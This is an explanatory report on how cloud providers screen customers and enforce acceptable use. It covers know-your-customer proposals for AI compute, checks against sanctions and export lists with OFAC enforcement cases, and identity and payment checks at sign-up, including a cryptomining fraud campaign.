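# How Cloud Providers Screen Customers and Enforce Acceptable Use

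## What a cloud provider can know about its customers

A cloud provider owns or leases buildings full of computers and rents them out over the internet for an hour, a month or several years. Before and during the rental, it checks whether the customer's payment will clear, whether a government has forbidden business with the customer, how many machines the account may use at once, and whether anyone is using them for spam, hacking or other things the contract forbids. Providers built these checks for commercial and legal reasons. Since about 2023, researchers and governments have asked whether providers could use the same checks to identify who is renting the chips that train advanced AI, and to block some of those customers. These chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many simple calculations at once.

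### What customers rent, and from whom

The smallest common product is a virtual machine, a slice of a physical computer that behaves like a separate computer. Several customers may share the same hardware. A customer who needs more can rent a whole GPU server, which typically holds eight GPUs. This is called "bare metal" when the provider doesn't run its own software layer on the machine. Companies that train large models reserve clusters of hundreds or thousands of servers, joined by a fast internal network, under a negotiated contract. In all three cases the customer chooses the software, and the service is usually called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The definition of IaaS that US regulators proposed in 2024, quoted in comments by the digital-rights group CDT (2024), is based on the customer's ability to run software "that is not predefined."

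*GPUaaS*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the provider of a managed platform runs the infrastructure while the customer looks after applications and data, and that with software as a service the provider runs nearly everything. This matters for screening because a provider that runs the software has a much better idea of what the customer is doing with it.

To rent cloud services, a customer opens an account, which is a login with a set of permissions and a record of the machines it has started. A company may have dozens of accounts, one for each team or project, and group them into an organization under a central administrator. The billing relationship, which determines who receives the invoice, is separate, and one payer can cover many accounts. The person who opened the account can also give passwords and access keys to employees, contractors or software without any of them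 going through the sign-up page.

Four kinds of business rent out computing power. Hyperscalers are the few very large general-purpose clouds. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives figures from the analyst firm Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026, when companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure. Amazon Web Services (AWS) took 26% of that spending, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and China's Alibaba 4% each. Neoclouds are newer specialists whose main business is GPUs. CoreWeave, the largest, had 2%, and Channel Dive lists Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda as rising competitors. These percentages cover storage and ordinary processors as well as GPUs, so they probably understate the neoclouds' importance in AI.

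Resellers buy cloud service and sell it on, often under their own name and with their own invoices. Peer-to-peer marketplaces are websites that match people who own GPUs, sometimes only a handful, with people who want to rent them. The marketplace may own no machines. Synergy's published ranking has no entry for either group.

### Five questions about one customer

"Who is the customer?" can mean at least five things: who signed up, who pays, who owns the customer, who uses the machines, and what they run on them. For a hobbyist with a credit card, the first four answers are the same person, but when companies are involved they are often different people or organizations.

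Suppose a small startup rents one server with eight GPUs through a reseller, which gets the server from a large cloud. The startup's chief engineer fills in the reseller's sign-up form, and the startup pays the reseller's monthly invoice. An investor abroad owns 60% of the startup through a holding company. Two contractors in a third country do the work, adapting a freely available language model to summarize legal documents.

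| Question | True answer | What the large cloud may have on file |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed up? | The startup's chief engineer | The reseller |
| Who pays? | The startup, through the reseller | The reseller's bank details |
| Who owns the customer? | The investor abroad | At most, the reseller's owners |
| Who uses the machines? | Two contractors in a third country | Connection times and internet addresses |
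| What do they run? | Further training of an existing model | Eight GPUs, busy for a month |

Nobody in this example has lied, and the cloud provider's records are accurate, but they list the wrong party for most of the questions an investigator would ask. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars, told the US Commerce Department that the owner of the hardware may have no reason to hold the end customer's contact or payment details, and that resellers guard their customer lists as a commercial asset. The software industry association BSA (2024) likewise wrote that US providers cannot see into a reseller's environment.

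Ownership is the fact about a customer that a provider is least likely to learn by chance, because a payment can clear and an engineer can log in without revealing who controls the company. The 2024 US proposal would therefore have required providers to ask for it. According to Mondaq, it would have defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it. The investor in the example would meet both tests, with or without the holding company.

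### What the provider sees by default

A provider collects a good deal of information about its customers because it has to send bills and keep machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) is the most detailed public account of this information. It draws on interviews with six commercial providers and on the privacy policies of six, including those of AWS, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Lambda. It also examines how easily a customer could falsify each kind of record.

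Names, billing addresses, card details, device identifiers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet) are the easiest customer information to fake. A customer can route traffic through another country or open the account with someone else's details. Billing records, which show which machines an account had and for how many hours, are very hard to disguise because the customer needs the machines to do the work. Power consumption and the traffic between machines, which providers record to keep the service running reliably, fall in between. Some providers also record how hard each chip is working. A customer could alter these patterns, but the job would probably run more slowly.

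So a provider's most reliable knowledge is about how much computing an account used, and its least reliable knowledge is about who was behind it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, build their proposal on the first half of that. Providers bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into a ceiling on the number of calculations performed:

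maximum operations = number of chips × seconds rented × peak operations per second per chip

Suppose the startup keeps its eight GPUs for 30 days and each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Together they can do at most 8 × 2.6 million seconds × 10¹⁵, or about 2 × 10²² operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for large AI models at 10²⁶ operations, about 5,000 times higher. The provider can therefore rule out, without opening any files, that this server trained such a model that month, but it can't tell whether the startup has 5,000 more servers elsewhere.

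Traffic and power records allow a rougher guess at the type of work. Training a very large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular exchanges between machines and little traffic to the outside internet. A model that answers the public's questions has much more outside traffic. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a 2022 experiment by Weiss and colleagues in which a classifier distinguished AI jobs built on ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. That result came from a controlled setting, and researchers in studies of this kind mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

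### What it normally does not see

The provider does not normally read the customer's code or data, and it knows what the customer is using the service for only from what the customer says. This is partly a choice, since the provider controls the building and the hardware, but several factors make that choice hard to change.

BSA told the Commerce Department that many providers have agreed in their contracts not to access customers' data except in narrow circumstances, and that some local laws limit them further. The US Stored Communications Act, a privacy law, also generally bars a provider from giving customer records to the government without legal process. The government generally needs a subpoena for basic details such as name and payment method, a court order for other records, and a warrant for content. BSA cited the Act in objecting to compulsory reporting, but the Act does not stop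 a provider from looking at its own billing records or acting on them.

Encryption can prevent a provider from seeing what its customers store or run. Customers often encrypt stored files and network traffic, and some providers now sell "confidential computing," in which the processor keeps data sealed off even while working on it, so the provider's own staff cannot read it. Egan and Heim count this among the reasons a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. The same technology might eventually help by letting a customer prove a particular fact about a job without revealing the rest, but *Governing Through the Cloud* treats that use as still needing development.

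The need to keep customers' trust also limits what a provider can learn about them. Companies put trade secrets on rented machines, sometimes ones owned by a competitor, and would leave a provider they suspected of reading those secrets. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint letter from trade associations, warned that even reporting on large AI models would undermine trust in US providers.

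Accounts differ on how much these limits prevent a provider from knowing what its customers are doing. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says that providers lack the means to monitor workloads and have "no way of knowing" when a customer is training an AI model. That is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which the six providers said they often collect data on how clusters behave and use it to understand customers' workloads. The accounts probably differ partly because the coalition speaks mostly for small and medium-sized firms, many of which host websites rather than rent out GPU clusters. They also differ because a provider can watch a program's electricity use without being able to read the program. The coalition's claim may well be right for a small web host, but it looks too strong for a company renting out ten thousand linked GPUs, which could at least tell that a huge training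 run was going on, even if it couldn't tell what the model was for.

### Four reasons to check

A provider may check a customer because the law requires it, because it wants to be paid, because a supplier or government has made the check a condition of something the provider wants, or because its own policy requires it.

Sanctions law imposes the clearest legal duty to screen customers. Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has also required data centers, among others, to examine customers' ownership for links to arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Most of the checks an ordinary customer meets at sign-up exist to protect revenue, since someone with a stolen card can run up a large bill before the first invoice goes unpaid.

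Outside parties usually impose conditions on cloud providers by attaching them to scarce goods. Nvidia gives its "cloud partners" priority access to new GPUs, and A&O Shearman notes that in return they must deploy the chips in approved environments. A government can similarly attach terms to an export license. Providers set the remaining rules voluntarily, such as bans on uses that are legal.

How far a check goes depends largely on its purpose. A fraud team has little reason to investigate a shell company that pays in advance from a genuine bank account, but a sanctions team may have a strong reason to. A provider can drop a voluntary rule, but not a legal duty, by revising its terms of service. A single procedure often serves several purposes. For example, a verified company name helps a provider collect debts and search a sanctions list.

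### Why AI policy became interested

In January 2021, an executive order told the US Commerce Department to draft identity checks for cloud customers. The order, the first US move in this area, responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets, and had little to do with AI. AI became a concern because of export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim pointed to this gap in 2023, and noted that no law required US providers to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced computing. They proposed borrowing "know your customer" (KYC) rules from banking, for the largest users only.

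In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a later submission to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that an exporter loses control of a chip once it has shipped, while a cloud provider can measure use continuously and cut it off at any moment. They acknowledge that this advantage depends on knowing who the user is. A determined customer can also split a large job among several accounts or providers.

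The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that verifying foreign customers' identities would be unlikely to reduce abuse of US infrastructure. But the committee was thinking of hackers, who need a few machines for a short time and can use stolen accounts. Someone training a frontier model needs thousands of GPUs for weeks and will usually have to negotiate a contract for them, which gives the provider far more opportunity to ask questions.

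### Where the evidence comes from

Providers keep the details of their screening secret, partly because publishing the rules would show fraudsters how to evade them. Almost no outsiders know how many customers a given provider turns away, or which signals it uses to decide. They have to rely on contracts, technical documentation, comments to regulators, enforcement cases and press reports, each of which has its own slant. For example, a privacy policy lists what a company may collect but doesn't show that anyone checks it, and enforcement cases describe screening failures but omit successes.

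Comments to regulators are the richest of these sources, though their writers usually have a stake in the outcome. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse* (2024) reports that Microsoft and Google Cloud argued their existing measures met the government's aims. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared the Commerce Department's estimate of $39 per identity check with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Both figures may be accurate, but a bank's review can take months, and nobody had proposed anything so thorough for every cloud account.

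## Checking customers against sanctions and export-control lists

Denied-party screening means checking customers against government lists of restricted people and organizations. Cloud providers do it, as do banks, exporters and online shops. Depending on the list, a provider that finds a match may have to refuse the customer altogether, or may only have to avoid sending the customer certain goods.

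### The lists and what they forbid

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the strictest US list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). It names terrorists, drug traffickers, arms makers and companies close to sanctioned governments, among others. US citizens, residents and companies may not do business with anyone on the list and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party. Renting out any server, even an old or slow one, counts as doing business.

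The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps two export-control lists. Suppliers need a license to send an organization on the Entity List any goods, software or technology specified in its listing. The Denied Persons List covers people and companies that have lost their export privileges, usually for breaking the rules. Other companies are barred from helping them obtain items covered by US export law. Neither list prohibits services that involve no export.

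The European Union and the United Kingdom keep sanctions lists that work more like the Treasury's. Both freeze a listed party's assets and prohibit companies under their jurisdiction from giving it money or other economic resources.

| List | Main effect | Does it forbid renting a server to the listed party? |
|---|---|---|
| SDN List (US Treasury) | No dealings, and a freeze on property | Yes, unless the Treasury grants a license |
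| Entity List (US Commerce) | License needed for exports of specified items | Not by itself |
| Denied Persons List (US Commerce) | No exports of items under US export law | Not by itself |
| EU and UK sanctions lists | Asset freeze, and no funds or economic resources | Often, for companies under EU or UK jurisdiction |

Civil liability for breaking US sanctions is strict, so OFAC can penalize a company that did not know it was dealing with a blocked party. But prosecutors must prove that a defendant acted willfully to win a criminal conviction, and OFAC sets higher penalties for reckless or deliberate conduct. In its settlement with Microsoft, OFAC (2023) acknowledged that the evidence did not show that the company's US offices or management knew of the forbidden sales at the time. This counted in Microsoft's favor, but the company still had to pay. In September 2026, OFAC moved its penalty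 procedures into a new part of its regulations, which the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as a record of existing practice.

Sanctions law prohibits dealing with blocked parties but largely leaves companies to decide how to avoid it. A provider that screened no one but happened to have no blocked customers would generally not have broken any sanctions rule. Companies screen to protect themselves, because they can be liable even if they didn't know a customer was blocked, so each provider decides how much to spend on screening.

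### From a sign-up form to a match

Screening starts with the details a customer enters at sign-up. Mr. Sanctions' *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015 for Apparent Violations* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog, describes a basic check at Pegasus, a freight forwarder with about a dozen employees. Pegasus told its staff to compare each party's name, address, email, phone number and other details with the SDN List. A cloud provider can also check the IP address and payment details.

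Software next puts the names into a standard form. It typically ignores capital letters, accents and punctuation, along with endings such as "LLC" that thousands of companies share. Names in other scripts need transliteration, which means spelling them in Latin letters. The same Russian company might appear as "Stroygazmontazh" on a list and "Stroigazmontazh" on an order form, and a letter-by-letter comparison would match neither spelling to the Cyrillic original. OFAC found that Microsoft's screening missed listed parties' Cyrillic and Chinese names, although many customers in Russia and China had entered their details in their own scripts. Transliterating Chinese also creates false matches, because many different characters share one Latin spelling, and "Li Wei" could be any of a very large number of people.

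Since spellings vary, the software looks for names that are close as well as names that are identical. This is fuzzy matching. One simple method counts how many single-letter changes would turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer name)

"Stroigazmontazh" differs from "Stroygazmontazh" by one letter in 15, which gives a similarity score of 0.93. "Krimea" differs from "Crimea" by one letter in six and scores 0.83. At a threshold of 0.85, the first pair produces an alert and the second doesn't. Commercial products use more elaborate measures, including some based on how names sound, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

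The "Krimea" example comes from OFAC (2020), which found that Amazon had accepted orders with addresses in "Yalta, Krimea." Amazon's software flagged neither the spelling nor the city, although Crimea, the Ukrainian region that Russia seized in 2014, is under a US embargo. A looser matching threshold or a list of city names would have caught those orders. But in several hundred other instances, the software failed to flag correctly spelled names and addresses from the SDN List, which a strict threshold cannot explain. OFAC concluded that the automated process did not fully analyze all the relevant customer and transaction data.

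An alert then goes to a person, who looks for facts that separate the customer from the listed party, such as a different birth date, country or company registration number. This can take research. After its violations came to light, Microsoft set up an investigative team that works in 16 foreign languages. The team reads corporate documents and checks physical and email addresses. Microsoft's earlier system had not combined the names, addresses and tax numbers that the company held in different databases.

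Human review also fails, sometimes even when the records identify the real customer. Extreme Networks, a US supplier of networking equipment and cloud subscriptions, sold to a Russian missile manufacturer called MMZA between 2018 and 2022. Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026) recounts how Extreme's Russian subsidiary wrote the name of another company, DEMZ, on all nine orders. Extreme's compliance staff screened every order, and seven carried MMZA email addresses or its Moscow office address. The staff twice asked the distributor for the end user's website and received MMZA's both times. When they raised concerns, the distributor called this a mistake and supplied another address, and they approved the orders. They also approved an MMZA employee's registration on Extreme's customer portal after the employee had ignored their request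 for a company name, address and corporate email.

The closest equivalent at a cloud provider would be an account whose stated company doesn't match its administrator's email domain. This mismatch is easy to detect automatically, but it is also common among honest customers, because some use personal addresses or work for subsidiaries with other names.

### Rescreening and country blocking

A customer who passes screening may be added to a sanctions list later. OFAC often adds names to the SDN List and removes others. Baker McKenzie reports that in September 2026 OFAC updated the list as part of a campaign against Iran and, eight days later, removed the people it had listed under an expired order on Ethiopia. Providers therefore have to check their existing customers against each new version. In a number of cases, Microsoft did this late and kept serving customers after OFAC had listed them.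 It has since moved to what OFAC calls "persistent" screening, which runs continuously instead of only when a sale takes place.

Rescreening matters more for a cloud provider than for a retailer because the provider continues to serve customers after the sale. If a customer is added to a sanctions list after signing up, the provider has to find the account and switch it off, as Microsoft did for a time in 2025 with Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner under EU sanctions.

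A few places are under embargoes so broad that a US provider generally has to refuse ordinary customers there, whether or not their names are on a list. Providers block these places by looking up the country associated with a visitor's IP address and checking it against the billing address and card. The lookup tables go out of date as internet companies reassign IP addresses, so Amazon agreed as part of its settlement to update its tables automatically.

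Users can evade the block by routing their traffic through another country. Location checks can also miss prohibited transactions when customers aren't hiding where they are. Amazon processed orders for people at the Iranian embassies in Tokyo and Brussels, and OFAC counted these as apparent violations.

The block also has to be switched on. TradeStation, a US online broker, disabled its location filter to install a software update, and an employee forgot to turn the filter back on, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Settles Violations of Sanctions Involving Prohibited Securities Trading*. New software had also disabled the firm's second filter, and the tool meant to test both was broken. TradeStation paid $1,110,661 to settle 481 apparent violations.

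China is not under an embargo of this kind. Most trade with it is lawful, and country blocking for sanctions purposes affects almost no Chinese customers. This leaves a large gap for anyone who hopes to use existing sanctions controls to stop Chinese AI developers from using American chips.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider receives one million sign-ups in a year, and ten come from people or companies on the SDN List who give their real names. If the software raises an alert on 1% of sign-ups and catches nine of the ten, it produces 10,000 alerts, of which 9,991 are false. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones lead to a similar result because so few customers are blocked parties.

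If screening flags one percent of a million customers, it produces 10,000 alerts. Nine are true matches, and the other 9,991 concern innocent people. At five minutes each, reviewing them all takes 833 hours, so a reviewer would work about 93 hours on average, or more than two working weeks, between true matches. Reviewers probably wouldn't stay fully alert for that long.

The provider could raise the threshold so that only 0.1% of sign-ups cause an alert. We assume the stricter setting catches six of the ten.

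| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Listed customers caught, out of ten | 9 | 6 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 9,991 | 994 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.09% | 0.6% |
| Review time at five minutes each | 833 hours | 83 hours |

Raising the threshold saves 750 hours of work but lets three more blocked customers through, and more than 99% of alerts are still false. The additional customers missed are those whose details differ most from the list because of an unusual transliteration, a shortened company name or a deliberate misspelling. Under strict liability, each missed customer is expensive, since one who stays for a year may generate a new violation with every transaction. All nine of Extreme's apparent violations came from one customer.

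Better data improves the trade-off more than any choice of threshold does. If the provider holds a birth date or a company registration number, software can dismiss most of the false alerts, and the provider can keep the looser threshold. But under the AWS customer agreement of June 2026, a customer needs only a valid email address and a valid form of payment to open an account, and providers lose some sign-ups with every question they add.

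The calculation leaves out blocked customers who sign up under someone else's name, whom the software can't catch at any setting. Microsoft's screening system, for example, at first rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a Russian oil and gas company that OFAC had listed in 2014. Employees of Microsoft's Russian office then arranged the orders under a pseudonym.

### Companies that appear on no list

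Sanctions law blocks many companies that don't appear on any list. Under the Treasury's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC adds their stakes together, so if one blocked person owns 30% of a company and another owns 20%, US companies may not deal with it. If they own 30% and 19%, the rule doesn't apply, although OFAC may still list the company by name.

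The ownership test applies separately at each link in a chain of companies. If a blocked person owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B, both companies are blocked, even though the person's indirect stake in B is only 25%. In the earlier example of a startup renting eight GPUs through a reseller, a foreign investor owned 60% of the startup through a holding company. If OFAC listed that investor, the startup would be blocked from the same day. The large cloud has only the reseller on file, and a search for the reseller's name or the startup's would find nothing.

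Extreme Networks overlooked an end user's sanctioned owner before anyone started falsifying orders. In 2018 it bought customer contracts from a Russian firm, and one openly named MMZA as the end user. MMZA wasn't on the SDN List then, but its majority owner since 2002 had been Almaz Antey, a state arms company that OFAC listed in 2014. Extreme's reviewers read the contract but missed the link. Microsoft's software also missed companies owned by listed parties.

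To apply the rule, a provider needs ownership data, which it can buy from specialist firms, look up in company registers or request from the customer. Registers vary greatly in quality, and some entries show only the first layer of owners. A 2024 US proposal for cloud customers used an ownership threshold of 25%. A form that asks only about owners at or above that level would miss a company in which three blocked people each held 20%, for a combined 60%.

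The Entity List had no such ownership rule until 2025. A separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed organization was not automatically subject to the same restrictions. On September 30, 2025, BIS issued what exporters call the affiliates rule. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's daily record of regulations, the rule automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed entities together own at least half, directly or indirectly, including companies further down the ownership chain.

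Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, so the rule remains suspended as of early December 2026. The extension gives no policy reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the trade truce between Washington and Beijing. Companies may have to resume tracing owners at short notice in January, or BIS may postpone the rule again.

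BIS estimated that the first year's suspension would mean 245 fewer license applications. That is a small number for a rule that covers subsidiaries worldwide, but it doesn't include the work of investigating customers' owners. An exporter has to do that work before it can tell whether to apply, and most investigations would end without an application.

### What the failures cost

Amazon's 2020 settlement concerned its retail websites rather than AWS, and most of the orders were for low-value goods. Microsoft's 2023 settlement is closer to the cloud business because customers activated and managed their downloaded software through servers partly in the United States, which made it a continuing service. In Russia, a reseller signed the contract with the customer and collected the money, and Microsoft billed the reseller. OFAC named incomplete information about end customers as one cause of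 the violations, and reseller arrangements in cloud computing create the same problem.

The Commerce Department penalized Microsoft separately over the Entity List. On seven occasions in 2016 and 2017, employees in Russia arranged software for two listed organizations, according to BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023). One was a state body involved in building the bridge from Russia to Crimea, and the other built warships for the Russian navy. The employees placed orders for the state body in the names of unlisted parties, and they added licenses for the shipbuilder to the contracts of unlisted affiliates.

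The two later cases involve Extreme Networks and IPI Partners, whose businesses are related to cloud hosting. IPI Partners, a private equity firm that invests in data centers, settled in December 2025 over transactions that indirectly involved the sanctioned Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. *Sanctions in a Snap* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, reports the settlement amount.

| Company and year | Apparent or alleged violations | Penalty | What went wrong |
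|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2020 (Treasury) | Transactions worth about $269,000 | $134,523 | Software missed place names, embassies and exact matches |
| Microsoft, 2023 (Treasury) | 1,339 | $2,980,265.86 | Hidden end customers, late rescreening, missed owners and scripts |
| Microsoft, 2023 (Commerce) | 7 occasions | $624,013, less a credit of $276,382 | Orders under unlisted names |
| IPI Partners, 2025 (Treasury) | 51 | $11,485,352 | Indirect dealings with a sanctioned investor |
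| Extreme Networks, 2026 (Treasury) | 9 | $1,529,685 | Missed owner, then a false end user |

The penalties bear little relation to the number of violations. Microsoft paid the Treasury about $2,200 per violation, Extreme about $170,000 and IPI about $225,000. Most of the difference comes from how OFAC calculates penalties. When a company reports itself and the case is not "egregious," OFAC starts from half the value of the transactions. Amazon paid exactly that amount, though the legal maximum was more than $1 billion. Extreme also reported itself, but OFAC judged its conduct egregious and started from half the legal maximum. IPI did not report itself, and OFAC started from $14.4 million.

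A fine of $134,523 is trivial for a company of Amazon's size, so it can't be the only reason Amazon hired more compliance staff and rebuilt its screening. The much larger maximum fine was probably a stronger reason. A company that looks for its own mistakes and reports them pays very little, but OFAC can fine it many times more per violation if it judges the company reckless or finds the violation first.

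### Renting a chip was not exporting it

For many years, US export rules did not treat remote computing as an export. In 2008 a company asked BIS how the rules applied to "grid and cloud computing." BIS (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider was therefore "not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer." If the user sent the results of a calculation abroad, the provider was not the exporter.

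The opinion had limits. A provider would be exporting if it gave the user controlled software to download or unpublished technical instructions. A separate rule barred Americans from providing any service that they knew would directly assist chemical or biological weapons programs anywhere, or missile programs in certain countries. "Knowing" included being aware of a high probability that the service would do so. BIS also warned that the Treasury might still require a license for some destinations or persons, because sanctions law covers services.

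Five years later, a company asked about online stores where customers use software on the seller's servers without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning and found no export of software, even when the users were foreign governments and the software contained restricted encryption.

As a result, the rules treated two kinds of restricted customer differently. An SDN could not buy or rent a GPU from an American company. A Chinese company that was only on the Entity List needed a license to buy an advanced GPU and would probably be refused, but it could lawfully rent the same model in a data center in Virginia or Malaysia. Chinese institutions did obtain such access, sometimes through intermediaries. The many Chinese companies on no list could also lawfully rent these chips, although after October 2022 they could not freely import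 them because they were in China.

The Commerce Department penalized Microsoft over software that two Russian customers downloaded and the keys they received to activate it, both of which count as exports. The 2014 opinion suggests that no software would have been exported if they had used an equivalent program that stayed on Microsoft's servers, although both customers would still have been on the Entity List.

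The 2009 letter addressed a narrower case than the ones people later applied it to. The company had described a service for storing data or "running pre-determined programs," and had told BIS that the provider couldn't see which application a customer was running. BIS said that different facts could lead to different obligations. Renting a thousand linked GPUs and installing one's own training software differs from the service the company described. Still, the government and the industry both treated the principle as general. As late as July 2026, AWS told customers on its export-compliance page that providing cloud services "is not an export-controlled activity."

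The remote-access rule of November 2026 ended the older exemption for some large-scale computing provided to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the exemption considerably but does not abolish it.

### What AWS customers promise

A provider can refuse customers whom the law would let it serve, and AWS does so in its contract. By accepting the AWS customer agreement, a customer warrants that neither it nor its financial institutions are under sanctions or on any government's list of restricted parties. This warranty also covers "any party that owns or controls you or your financial institutions." The agreement's examples of such lists include the Entity List, the SDN List and those of the United Nations, the EU and its member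 states.

The AWS contract goes further than the export rules did. An Entity List company that rented an AWS server before November 2026 would have broken its contract, even though it might not have broken any export rule. The contract's ownership clause is also broader than the 50 percent rule, since it mentions control and sets no minimum stake. As written, it puts a subsidiary of an Entity List company in breach even while the affiliates rule is suspended.

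The customer makes this warranty, though, by ticking a box or simply by starting to use the service, so it doesn't show that AWS has checked anyone's ownership. It mainly helps AWS if it turns out to be false, because AWS can then suspend the account for a material breach without showing that the customer did anything harmful with the machines, and can pass some of the legal costs on to the customer.

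The promise also covers only the customer and its owners. The agreement makes customers responsible for how their own users behave and requires them to cut off any user they find breaking the rules, but the trade clause does not make customers warrant that those users are not on the lists. It makes the customer "solely responsible" for complying with trade law when it provides content to them. A company that is not listed and has no listed owners can therefore make every statement in the clause truthfully while an Entity List company uses the machines.

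## Identity, payment and fraud checks when an account is opened

A customer can promise AWS that it isn't under sanctions by ticking a box, but showing that it can pay takes slightly more effort. Providers often call the checks at sign-up "identity verification," but that phrase can mean checking that a payment method works, that the person or company named on the form exists, or that the applicant is that person or may act for that company. A thief with a stolen card can pass the first two checks without passing the third, because the card works until its owner reports it and the name on it belongs to a real person.

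An ordinary sign-up shows that the applicant's card works, but gives only weak evidence that the card belongs to the applicant or that the applicant is who they claim to be. To test a card, the provider asks the customer's bank to set aside a small sum, often a dollar or less, and releases it later. The bank's approval shows that the card is open and can cover that amount. The provider can also compare the name and billing address with the bank's records, but someone who bought stolen card details may have those too. A code sent to a phone shows that the applicant can receive messages at that number, but not who the number belongs to.

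Microsoft's *Build in the cloud with an Azure account* describes the phone and card checks as a way to confirm that account holders are "real people and not bots." An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Free cloud features and trial offer* gave nearly the same reason.

### Opening an account at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

At AWS, the applicant enters an email address and a password, chooses "personal" or "business," fills in contact details and accepts the customer agreement. The applicant then provides a payment method, a billing address and a phone number, and AWS sends a code to that number by text message or automated call. Some applicants also have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. AWS places a temporary hold on the card, which lasts three to five days. It tells customers that activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours,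 and that anyone still waiting should look for emails requesting more information.

Choosing a "business" account at AWS doesn't by itself lead to a check on the business. Personal and business accounts have the same features, according to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*, and the standard sign-up steps outside India don't include a company registration number.

Microsoft lets applicants sign up with an existing Microsoft or GitHub account. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account* lists the remaining steps as personal details, a phone check, a card check and an agreement. Microsoft rejects internet phone numbers, which are cheap to get in bulk, and doesn't keep the applicant's number as a contact for the account. The billing address must be in the country the applicant chose at the start, and people whose country is missing from the list of phone codes can't sign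 up. Microsoft also refuses prepaid and virtual cards for both paid and free accounts.

Google Cloud asks for a card or another payment method, and in some countries the customer must also verify a bank account. Google Cloud places a hold of up to $1 and creates a payments profile with the customer's name and address, plus a tax number where the law requires one.

Google asks for documents only "on rare occasions," after suspicious activity on a billing account. Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information* lists the required documents as a government photo ID and either the card itself or a bank statement. The customer's machines keep running during the check, but Google may suspend the account if the customer misses the deadline. This check is the closest Google's usual procedure comes to linking an applicant with a real person, and its stated aim is to confirm that the customer is the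 authorized owner of the payment method.

### The losses behind the checks

When a customer doesn't pay a bill, or the real owner of a stolen card disputes a charge, the provider loses the electricity and hardware time the account used. Free trials carry a similar risk, because one person can open a thousand accounts and get a trial with each.

Cryptocurrency mining makes this kind of theft profitable. Miners earn coins by running calculations, so they can turn computing time into money without finding a buyer for it. Mining on rented servers often costs more than the coins are worth, but miners who don't pay for the servers still profit.

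*PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the largest well-documented sign-up campaign of this kind. It traces a South African-based group from August 2019 to late 2022. The group opened more than 130,000 accounts on various platforms, including 100,723 on Heroku, a service for running applications. At the campaign's peak in November 2022, the group's software opened three to five accounts a minute on the code-hosting site GitHub and solved GitHub's CAPTCHA with simple image analysis. Some accounts left unpaid bills, and one of the largest that Unit 42 found was $190. The researchers inferred that the group had used stolen or fake cards.

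In Cloud Security Alliance's *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, the security firm Sysdig estimated that each free GitHub account in the campaign cost GitHub about $15 a month, and each account elsewhere cost its provider $7 to $10. At that rate, the Heroku accounts would have cost between $700,000 and $1 million if they had all run in the same month. The real monthly figure was probably far lower, since the group opened the accounts over many months and lost access to them as it went. Sysdig also estimated that a provider would lose more than $100,000 for every coin of Monero the group mined, at a time when one coin was worth less than $200.

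Card checks seem to discourage some cryptocurrency mining on free accounts. In 2023 Sysdig found miners using free Google Cloud access that came with online courses. Clark (2023) noted in *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* that ordinary trials look less efficient for miners because many require a card check and limit what the user can do. Google's $300 trial, for example, excludes GPUs and forbids mining.

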